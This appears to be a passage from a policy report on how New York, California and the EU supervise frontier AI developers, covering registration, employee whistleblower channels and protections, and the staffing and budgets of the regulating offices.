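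DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules yet. New York agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days, so a rule proposed in December could not ordinarily take effect before February. Unless DIGIT adopts an emergency rule, developers will start with only the statute and the registration form for guidance.

### The portal and the Attorney General's new unit

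DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that DIGIT will also oversee incident reports. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the office had just found its deputy director, so it had very little time to prepare.

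Attorney General Letitia James announced her own team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), a week after the portal opened. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. James (2026) writes in *Here's What My Office Did This Week* that the unit is part of that division and will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology.

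Besides its work on frontier models, ASSET will help enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, on intimate images made with AI, and on chatbot features that could harm children. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that further protections for children start in June 2027. The unit is also supposed to draft policy proposals and give technical advice to investigators elsewhere in the office.

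This could pull its attention away from safety frameworks. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot can complain to the Attorney General, and a thousand such complaints are hard to ignore. If a developer skips a test for biological weapons and no harm follows, nobody outside the company knows to complain. But a permanent team can keep technical staff and learn from each case, which should help when a complaint about a framework does arrive.

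### Sharing reports with other states

New York could also share what it learns with other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would give states a secure channel for confidential reports. State financial regulators already exchange confidential files when they jointly examine a company that operates in many states.

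Narayan's main concern is models that developers run only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A state without its own frontier AI law has no regular way to learn about these models. If officials in such a state had access to New York's reports, they could at least warn hospitals or power companies about a new danger.

The Act seems to let DIGIT share incident reports and internal-risk summaries with agencies outside New York, because it allows DIGIT to send them to "other governmental entities" without limiting these to the state's own. California could benefit too, because DIGIT might receive a report 12 days before the developer had to send one to Cal OES. Officials could also check whether a developer had told both states the same thing.

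Confidentiality could be the main obstacle to sharing reports with other states. The Act exempts shared reports from New York's public records law, but an agency in another state follows that state's law. California, for example, exempts incident reports that developers submit to Cal OES under SB 53, but that exemption might not cover a copy sent by New York. States would probably need a confidentiality agreement first, and perhaps changes to their own laws. Sharing could also be one-sided, since SB 53 does not clearly let Cal OES send its reports to New York.

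### Is a financial regulator a good choice?

The law firm Jones Walker notes the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement and contrasts the department with the emergency office California chose. The department has investigated hundreds of cybersecurity incidents. Its cybersecurity rule also sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, so its staff have experience with early reports that are short, incomplete and sometimes wrong.

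DIGIT could also borrow the rule's annual compliance statement. Big I New York's *NY CYBER REG* explains to insurance agencies that, by 15 April each year, every covered company must either certify that it materially complied or admit that it did not and identify which parts of the rule it did not follow. DIGIT could try to use its power over reporting to make AI developers state each year whether they had followed their frameworks and where they had departed from them. Such a statement would not prove compliance by itself, but a senior manager who had to sign it would want to check with the testing team first, and a false statement could give the Attorney General a much simpler case than a vague framework would.

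Banks and insurers also report cyberattacks to the department. In September 2026, it told them that powerful new AI models can be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. If an AI agent broke into a bank, the department might learn about it from the bank before the developer said anything. The bank's report would be evidence that the developer does not control, although the bank might not know which model was responsible.

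Alex Bores, who sponsored the Act in the State Assembly, compared it to New York's cybersecurity rule in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* in November 2025. He said that the state's minimum cybersecurity standards had stopped companies from cutting corners to keep up with competitors, and that the RAISE Act would do the same for AI. The comparison does not fit the final law very well, because the cybersecurity rule requires companies to take particular precautions, such as encrypting sensitive data and testing their own defences, while the RAISE Act lets each developer choose its own.

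One argument against the department is that it would struggle to assess the risks of AI models. Bank examiners have agreed measures, such as how much capital a bank holds against its loans, but no such measure exists for how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and few people who supervise insurers could judge whether a test of this was any good. The department is also weak on emergency planning because a financial regulator, unlike Cal OES, would have to call someone else in a disaster. According to Mondaq, the December text would have sent some documents to New York's homeland security and emergency agency instead.

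Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued in December 2025 that the Act gave state agencies too much authority. It was discussing the earlier text, but the objection also applies to the rulemaking power in the final one. Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argued that a second state law creates friction for developers. The final text addresses much of this objection by adopting California's definitions, though developers still face an extra form, an extra fee and a shorter deadline. The industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the plan for DIGIT as a source of the "clear, consistent framework" that businesses need.

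The department looks better suited to checking whether developers follow their frameworks than to judging whether the frameworks are good enough. But the Act gives it few of the powers that make it effective with banks. Its examiners' experience in questioning compliance departments is of little use if they cannot require those departments to meet with them.

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill that State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced in late October. The bill would require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power that a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to restrict a model in New York. The bill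 would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have no product or revenue.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, considers the examiners one of its most important parts. He told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to company information. Examiners with a legal mandate would not have to accept such terms. The federal government has also looked to finance for ideas. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in July the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models, similar to the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

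## Channels through which AI company employees can report to regulators

Suppose a framework requires a laboratory trial before every release to test whether the model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The trial falls behind schedule, but the developer releases the model anyway and claims in its public report that all required tests are complete. The engineer who should have run the trial knows it never took place, but an official who compares the framework with the report finds nothing wrong.

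AI company employees have been asking for a safe way to pass on what they know since at least June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) adds that most whistleblower laws protect only people who report a violation of the law, and many of the risks these employees feared were not illegal.

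The new laws change the engineer's situation because skipping a promised test can now be a violation. Her word alone would not prove one, since another team might have run the test without telling her, or the framework might allow an exception she has not read. But she can tell officials which records to demand, and the company would then have to produce them, admit that they do not exist, or lie in response to a formal request.

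### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened a channel for insiders at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI providers can use it, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions and whistleblowers can check their report's progress without giving their names.

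An inbox through which officials can reply is useful because a first tip is often too vague to act on. If an engineer writes only that a biology trial did not happen, an official can ask which model the trial concerned and who had booked the laboratory.

The Commission promises a high standard of confidentiality, but that may not protect an employee who reports a test that only four people knew about. If officials asked about that test specifically, the company would know that one of the four had talked. Officials could hide the source better by requesting the records of every test the framework requires.

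For the first eight months, people who used the European Commission's AI whistleblower tool had no new legal protection. The EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law against retaliation, has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Commission acknowledged the gap. Before that date, an employee fired over a report had to show that it also concerned something the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

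The Directive now gives strong protection to people who can rely on it. The engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of the AI Act. Breaking a framework does not automatically break the Act, but she does not have to prove that the missing trial violated the duty to assess severe risks. If the company dismisses her afterwards, it has to prove that it had a legitimate reason. She can go to the authorities without telling her employer first. She can also go to the press if the authorities take no appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months, or if the public is in imminent danger.

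### Does EU protection reach California?

Many of the people who would know about a skipped test work in California. The European Commission does not restrict its reporting tool by location, so an engineer in San Francisco can use it, and the AI Office can act on her report.

But the Directive probably does not protect her job. It works through the national laws of EU member states, and European rules generally assign employment disputes to the courts and law of the place where the employee works. An Irish court would have little reason to hear a case about an American company dismissing someone in San Francisco, even if the company had an office in Dublin. Staff in the Dublin office would have protection, but they are less likely to know what happened in a California laboratory. Google DeepMind's staff in London must rely on British law.

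The Code of Practice may help the San Francisco engineer a little. Signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the Code lists not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about severe risks as one sign of it. This covers staff outside Europe too. She could not sue under the Code if she were fired, but the AI Office could treat her dismissal as evidence that the company was not following it.

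### What California employees can report

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, mainly protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In its legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI expects the term to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but notes that courts may have to decide.

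A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General (including through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline), a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

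Whether the engineer is covered hardly matters if the company skips a test, because skipping it violates SB 53. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a manager. It protects her even if she complains to the manager who cancelled the test. In a 2023 case about a bartender who had asked for unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that the law protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation.

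SB 53's limits on coverage matter more when a developer follows a weak framework. Suppose the framework requires only a written exam, and the model passes, but an engineer still believes the model could help an amateur make a virus. The company has followed its framework, so she has no violation to report. SB 53 protects her only if she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to believe the danger reaches the Act's threshold for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify.

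It is also unclear what would happen to such a warning. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law, and section 1107.1 does not include Cal OES among the authorities to which it lets an employee report a danger.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report being shared.

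The quarterly rule may be the most valuable part, because it means a manager who cancelled a trial to meet a launch date can't keep the board from learning of the report by ignoring it. If the monthly updates show that the company is doing nothing, the engineer can still go to the Attorney General.

But the company runs the process, and SB 53 does not specify who at the company should be in charge. LawAI warns that employees may not trust a channel run by the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. It also notes that the Act does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who made a report.

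An employee may use the channel if she believes her concern in good faith, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under that section if the company identified and dismissed her.

### What happens if a California company retaliates

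An employee who sues under section 1107.1 must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard matters because companies rarely cite an employee's report as the reason for dismissing her.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53's additional protections would probably not have applied, since child-safety concerns rarely involve a catastrophic risk.

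A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from using their rights. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

LawAI is more critical of the penalties. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for violating the framework. For a large developer, the employee's lawsuit is probably a bigger deterrent than the retaliation fine, because it could lead to damages and expose internal messages about the missing trial.

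Staying anonymous can make that lawsuit harder to win. To show that her report contributed to her dismissal, the engineer will usually need evidence that the company knew or suspected she had made it.

California's hotline law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but does not specify what happens afterwards. LawAI's further criticism, that California does not require the Attorney General to protect the identities of people who report, is therefore slightly overstated. Members of the public also cannot use the California Public Records Act to obtain covered employees' reports, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters.

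### New York's portal and its general labour law

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the request applies to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and does not single out a company. Her office is interested in more than safety frameworks, and mentions weak data security and computer hacking among the offences it can pursue.

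The New York Attorney General's office launched the portal in October 2019 and presented it as the first of its kind in the country, according to Maimin and McGee (2019), in *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*. FindKnowDo's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* explained that, at launch, people who wanted to stay anonymous had to use Tor, a browser that hides their location. They could upload files and used a unique code to exchange messages with officials.

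The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no ban on retaliation but preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so employees have to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law. An earlier bill included a ban, which Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) still listed in January.

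Section 740 is broader than California's protections in some ways. It covers former employees and many independent contractors. It also protects someone who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct is legal, and sets no minimum number of victims. An employee who thought her company's framework was dangerously weak would qualify for protection much more easily in New York than in California.

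However, she must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before she goes to a public body, which could give managers time to tamper with the evidence. The law makes exceptions if she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy or conceal evidence, or already knows about the problem and will not correct it. If her supervisor cancelled the trial, the second exception may well apply.

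If the company retaliates against an employee for reporting, she has two years to sue. She can ask for her job back, lost pay, legal fees and, if the company acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages. But section 740 does not hold employers to the demanding standard of proof that California does, and neither it nor the RAISE Act requires companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

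The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer that skips a test before then does not violate it. Until that date, the engineer's report would have to concern a danger or some other violation, such as a false claim to customers that the test was complete. After that, the Attorney General's portal will still suit her better than DIGIT's reporting form for the public, because the form is for critical safety incidents and a skipped test is not one.

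### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

When OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Under the EU Directive, employees cannot sign away their rights to report. Section 740 has no similar ban, though American courts often refuse to enforce agreements that would stop someone from reporting a violation to the authorities.

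These rules would not have given Kokotajlo everything he wanted, which included the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public. SB 53 does not expressly protect disclosure to the public, even when a danger is imminent, and section 740 covers reports to supervisors and public bodies.

The design of a laboratory trial or a list of test questions may be a trade secret. California's general whistleblower law does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. Section 1107.1 contains no such exception, which is another reason the engineer would benefit from being a covered employee.

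The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people, including contractors, from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers only trade secret claims, so it would not stop a company from dismissing an employee. The act also does not mention foreign officials, or warnings about a danger that breaks no law.

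The EU Directive allows someone to disclose trade secrets in a report if they meet its conditions and reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. The engineer in San Francisco would take a bigger legal risk by sending her company's test protocol to Brussels than to Sacramento. She may not need to send it, because the name of the missing trial, the date it should have taken place and the system that would hold its records could be enough for officials to make their own request.

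### Contractors and outside evaluators

Developers often use contractors to attack their models and look for dangerous abilities, so a contractor may be the person who knows that a test was skipped. SB 53 does not protect contractors, though LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee.

California's general whistleblower law should stop an outside evaluation firm from dismissing an employee for reporting an AI developer, because a state appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013) that the law also covers reports about other parties' violations. But SB 53 does not stop the developer from ending its contract with the firm, so a small evaluator that depends on two or three large customers would have a reason to discourage its staff from reporting.

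The EU Directive protects a wider range of people than SB 53. It covers contractors, suppliers' staff, and a firm for which the reporting person works. Ending that firm's contract early can count as retaliation. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. LawAI notes that SB 53's protections do not extend to relatives, although spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by forbidding employers to retaliate against an employee whose family member reported a violation.

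### Reporting to an authority elsewhere

The best authority for the engineer to report to depends heavily on where she works. The table assumes that she is an employee, that the developer sells its model in the EU and both states, and that the RAISE Act is in force. Courts have not tested most of these combinations.

| Her workplace | Report to the AI Office | Report to California's Attorney General | Report to New York's Attorney General |
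|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | EU protection unlikely; California protection uncertain | Protection under California law | Probably protection under California's general law |
| Dublin | Protection under the Irish law that carries out the Directive | Protection unlikely | Protection unlikely |
| New York City | Protection unlikely | Probably protection under section 740 | Protection under section 740, normally after she has told her employer |

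California's general law refers to "a government or law enforcement agency" and doesn't limit this to California agencies, so a report to a New York agency should qualify if it reveals a violation of state law. It is much less certain whether the phrase includes a European agency. Section 740 covers federal, state and local bodies, so it seems to exclude the AI Office.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers to follow up on a tip, but the employees most likely to have one would take the greatest legal risk by contacting it. An employee in San Francisco could report to California's Attorney General instead, but SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to pass the report on to the AI Office.

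### How many employees have reported?

None of the three authorities appears to have published how many reports it has received from AI companies' employees. California will probably be first, because SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of anonymised and combined reports, starting on 1 January 2027. The summary doesn't have to include reports from anyone other than covered employees, so it could omit a report from an engineer who relied on the general law.

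A low number of employee reports could mean that companies follow their frameworks, but it could also mean that employees are afraid to report or do not know that they can. SB 53 addresses the last possibility by requiring developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work or in writing at least once a year.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, though the amendment was still a proposal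 when they wrote in August. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

Grassley's bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law. Federal government employees already have protection under this standard. The bill would also cover former employees, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with lost pay and compensation, according to Capitol Releases. Companies could not use contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. The defence bill amendment would extend protection to contractors.

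Existing federal law protects only some AI employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud or violations of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer at a publicly traded developer could perhaps use it if the company had told investors that it had completed the missing trial.

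Grassley's standard would matter most to an employee in California who thinks her company's framework is too weak, because she would no longer have to show that more than 50 people were at risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the Hugging Face attack as an example. If an OpenAI employee had warned the government beforehand that the test environment was unsafe, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

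## The staff, budgets and expertise of the supervisors

The AI Office has about 40 people to supervise the most capable models, and New York's DIGIT announced its first full-time employee in September 2026. A detailed Model Report or a precise tip from an engineer is of little use if nobody at the agency has time to read it or knows enough to notice what is wrong.

### How many people work at the AI Office

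In 2026, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen replied in June that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit.

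A second unit, for regulation and compliance, also works on enforcement. Together the two units had 71 people in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to open during 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 additional people who would begin monitoring companies as enforcement started. These may be the same posts, in which case many of the new staff will arrive only after the Commission has decided whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

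| Team | Staff | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, total | More than 140 | June 2026 |
| AI Office, safety unit | 36 to just over 40 | June and July 2026 |
| AI Office, safety and compliance units together | 71 | August 2026 |
| DIGIT, New York | First full-time hire | September 2026 |
| ASSET, New York | Leader named, hiring under way | November 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, for comparison | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | August 2025 |

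The AI Office has missed its hiring targets before. In May 2024, the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). That December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, about 30 of them working on the AI Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the total was above 125 by about September 2025 and that the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year. That would have brought the total to at least 160, but in June 2026 Virkkunen still gave it as "more than 140". The 40 posts planned for 2027 could easily be filled late too.

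### Why hiring is slow

Job advertisements for the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. According to Transformer, this is a decent academic salary, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of European AI experts is very small, and that many of them prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

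Senior posts have been especially slow to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but about nine months later that post and the post of head of the safety unit were both still empty. Politis reported that by August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had fewer of these problems. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Transformer, citing figures from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that the institute started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million. The think tank's article *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* notes that within three months of its founding, the institute had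 recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies. At least two AI Office employees moved to the institute in 2025.

Still, the AI Office has hired some strong specialists. The safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and the British institute. Some people who could earn more elsewhere evidently accept the low pay, but it probably makes hiring 100 of them much harder than hiring 40.

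### More duties for the same office

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that gave the AI Office authority over companies' own chatbots, also made it responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament's summary of the amended law includes a promise that the Commission will give the office adequate staff, money and technical resources. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that when the Commission proposed the law in November 2025, the office planned to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under supervision.

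These duties could take staff away from safety frameworks. Companies must now label deepfakes and tell users when they are talking to a machine, and a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. As with chatbot complaints in New York, users can see and report breaches of these rules, but they can rarely tell when a company has skipped a safety test.

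The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI must also assess the service's risks under that law. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface wants the Commission's platform team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Both teams could then use OpenAI's documents about its models, though neither could simply adopt the other's conclusions.

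### New York's first hires

DIGIT's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman. He is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school, Spangler reported. His background suits enforcing a law that mainly requires companies to do what they promised, but the office will need other people to judge whether a laboratory trial was well designed.

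Besides reading reports, Gilman's team must register developers, publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the RAISE Act. It may also take on matters beyond frontier AI. Kaitlin Asrow, acting superintendent of the Department of Financial Services, described DIGIT to legislators as a central body for "digital safety and technological governance" that would stand alone but have the department's support (*Statement by DFS Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow*, 2026).

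The department has built specialist teams before. Asrow said she had tripled the staff who regulate cryptocurrency companies, and that the department had increased the headcount of its insurance fraud bureau by 28% in six months. But for those teams it could recruit bankers, lawyers and fraud investigators, who are much easier to find in New York than experts in testing AI models for biological risks.

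Developers' fees will pay for DIGIT's work on the RAISE Act. However, section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so the state presumably had to pay for the preparations itself. The fees also appear to cover only the department's costs. If so, the Attorney General's ASSET unit would depend on her office's ordinary budget, even though it is the unit that can sue developers for breaking their frameworks. The unit was still hiring when EconoTimes reported on it in November.

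California's SB 53 created no new supervisory office and charges developers no fee. Cal OES and the Attorney General must therefore fund this work from the state budget, where it competes with wildfire response at Cal OES and with the office's other lawsuits at the Attorney General's.

### How much time is there for each report?

A rough calculation shows what 40 people can do. It rests on four assumptions:

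- Ten companies provide models with systemic risk, the middle of the range that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected.
- Each company produces eight substantial files a year: four new Model Reports, two updates, one revised framework and one serious incident.
- The safety unit has 40 people, who each work 200 days a year after holidays and training.
- They spend a quarter of that time on these files and the rest on tests, information requests, guidance, meetings and management.

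Four Model Reports per company is plausible for a busy developer, since OpenAI published system cards for at least four models between February and September 2026. The reading time is a guess, and doubling it would double every result below.

The unit's 40 staff each work 200 days a year, for a total of 8,000 staff-days. Ten companies with eight files each produce 80 files, so a quarter of the unit's time, or 2,000 staff-days, allows 25 staff-days per file.

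| Situation | Files a year | Staff-days for reading | Staff-days per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies, 40 staff | 80 | 2,000 | 25 |
| Fifteen companies with twice as many files each, 40 staff | 240 | 2,000 | About 8 |
| Ten companies, 60 staff, if half the new posts go to the safety unit | 80 | 3,000 | About 38 |

With 25 staff-days per file, five specialists could spend a week comparing the Model Report with the company's framework, reading the sample answers and writing follow-up questions. With eight staff-days, they would have to choose which parts to read closely. The work also arrives unevenly, because rival companies often release models within weeks of each other and may submit their reports on release day.

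Formal requests for information add to the AI Office's workload. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies on 24 August. If each reply took ten staff-days to handle, the round would take more than 300 staff-days.

Testing models takes far more staff time than reading about them. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. If four people spent that long on each of the Code's four main risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), one model would take 320 staff-days. At that rate, testing five of the 40 new models would take 1,600 staff-days, a fifth of the unit's working year, and testing all 40 would take 12,800, well over the full year.

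The AI Office can probably read everything signatories send, but it can test only a few models itself. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech commentary, predicts that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints rather than systematic. That seems right for testing models but too pessimistic for reviewing paperwork, at least while only about ten companies have to send Model Reports.

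The two states have much less to read. If the laws cover eight large developers, each state would receive 32 quarterly summaries of internal risks and perhaps four incident reports a year. To check whether developers follow their frameworks, officials would also have to read eight published frameworks and about 32 transparency reports. At five staff-days per document, reading all 76 would take 380 staff-days, or roughly two people working full time. California's law requires officials to review only the incident reports, which would take 20 staff-days, a tenth of one full-time job.

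However, two people could not cover biology, cybersecurity and machine learning between them, and these figures leave out investigations. A single contested case, such as California's against OpenAI, could require more lawyers than the total staff needed for reading. The states will probably run short of experts and litigators sooner than readers.

### Would 160 people be enough?

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders reported in September 2026 that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter. Voss had earlier asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

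The size of the increase depends on which staff the 160 includes. If it includes both enforcement units, the planned posts would bring their total to about 111 by the end of 2027, more than two-thirds of that number. If it includes only the safety unit, that unit would have to quadruple in size.

On the assumptions above, reading every file and testing every new model would take about 14,800 staff-days a year, or 74 people working full-time. The AI Office would also need lawyers, managers, investigators and people to build the tests, so a staff of 160 does not seem excessive. That number would be harder to justify if the office tested only a handful of models a year and left the rest to contractors. But the chairs of the Code's safety chapter warned that the number of models above the threshold could reach the hundreds, in which case even 160 people would have to choose which files to read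 and which models to test.

The Commission has defended its capacity partly by citing help from elsewhere. Virkkunen noted in her reply to Müller that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the department that includes the AI Office. According to Uuk's summary, a New York Times investigation from September 2026 found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. Uuk also reports that Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like.

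### Charging the companies

New York's approach has a good precedent, because banks and insurers already pay most of the Department of Financial Services' budget. A supervisor funded by fees doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money, and its budget can grow as developers release more models. The companies can easily afford the fee, since a share of $750,000 a year would be at most 0.15% of any large developer's revenue. Eight developers paying that much would fund 20 staff at $300,000 each, including offices and equipment.

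The AI Act has no comparable fee for model providers, but the EU charges large online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission calculated their fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting those fees because the Commission had set out the method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the fees stand temporarily while the Commission corrected this. DIGIT could face a similar dispute if it bills developers before adopting a clear rule on how to divide the cost.

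The risk that a regulator becomes dependent on the companies that fund it seems small where payment is compulsory and the companies cannot choose another supervisor. A more serious limitation in Brussels is that extra money would not change the pay scales or the citizenship rule, so the AI Office could advertise more posts and still lose its preferred candidates.

### Borrowing staff

The Commission can borrow experts from national governments, and their home employers keep paying their salaries while they work in Brussels. This could be quicker than permanent recruitment, and it would let experts help with a single investigation without moving permanently. But if Europe has as few specialists as Pal suggests, borrowing one from Paris or Berlin leaves fewer there to carry out national authorities' own duties under the AI Act.

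AI companies have many more people suited to this work than regulators do. Someone who has run a developer's biology tests would know which records to request and which excuses to doubt. But an employee on loan to a regulator would read rivals' confidential reports before returning to their own company, and might have to judge a former manager's decisions.

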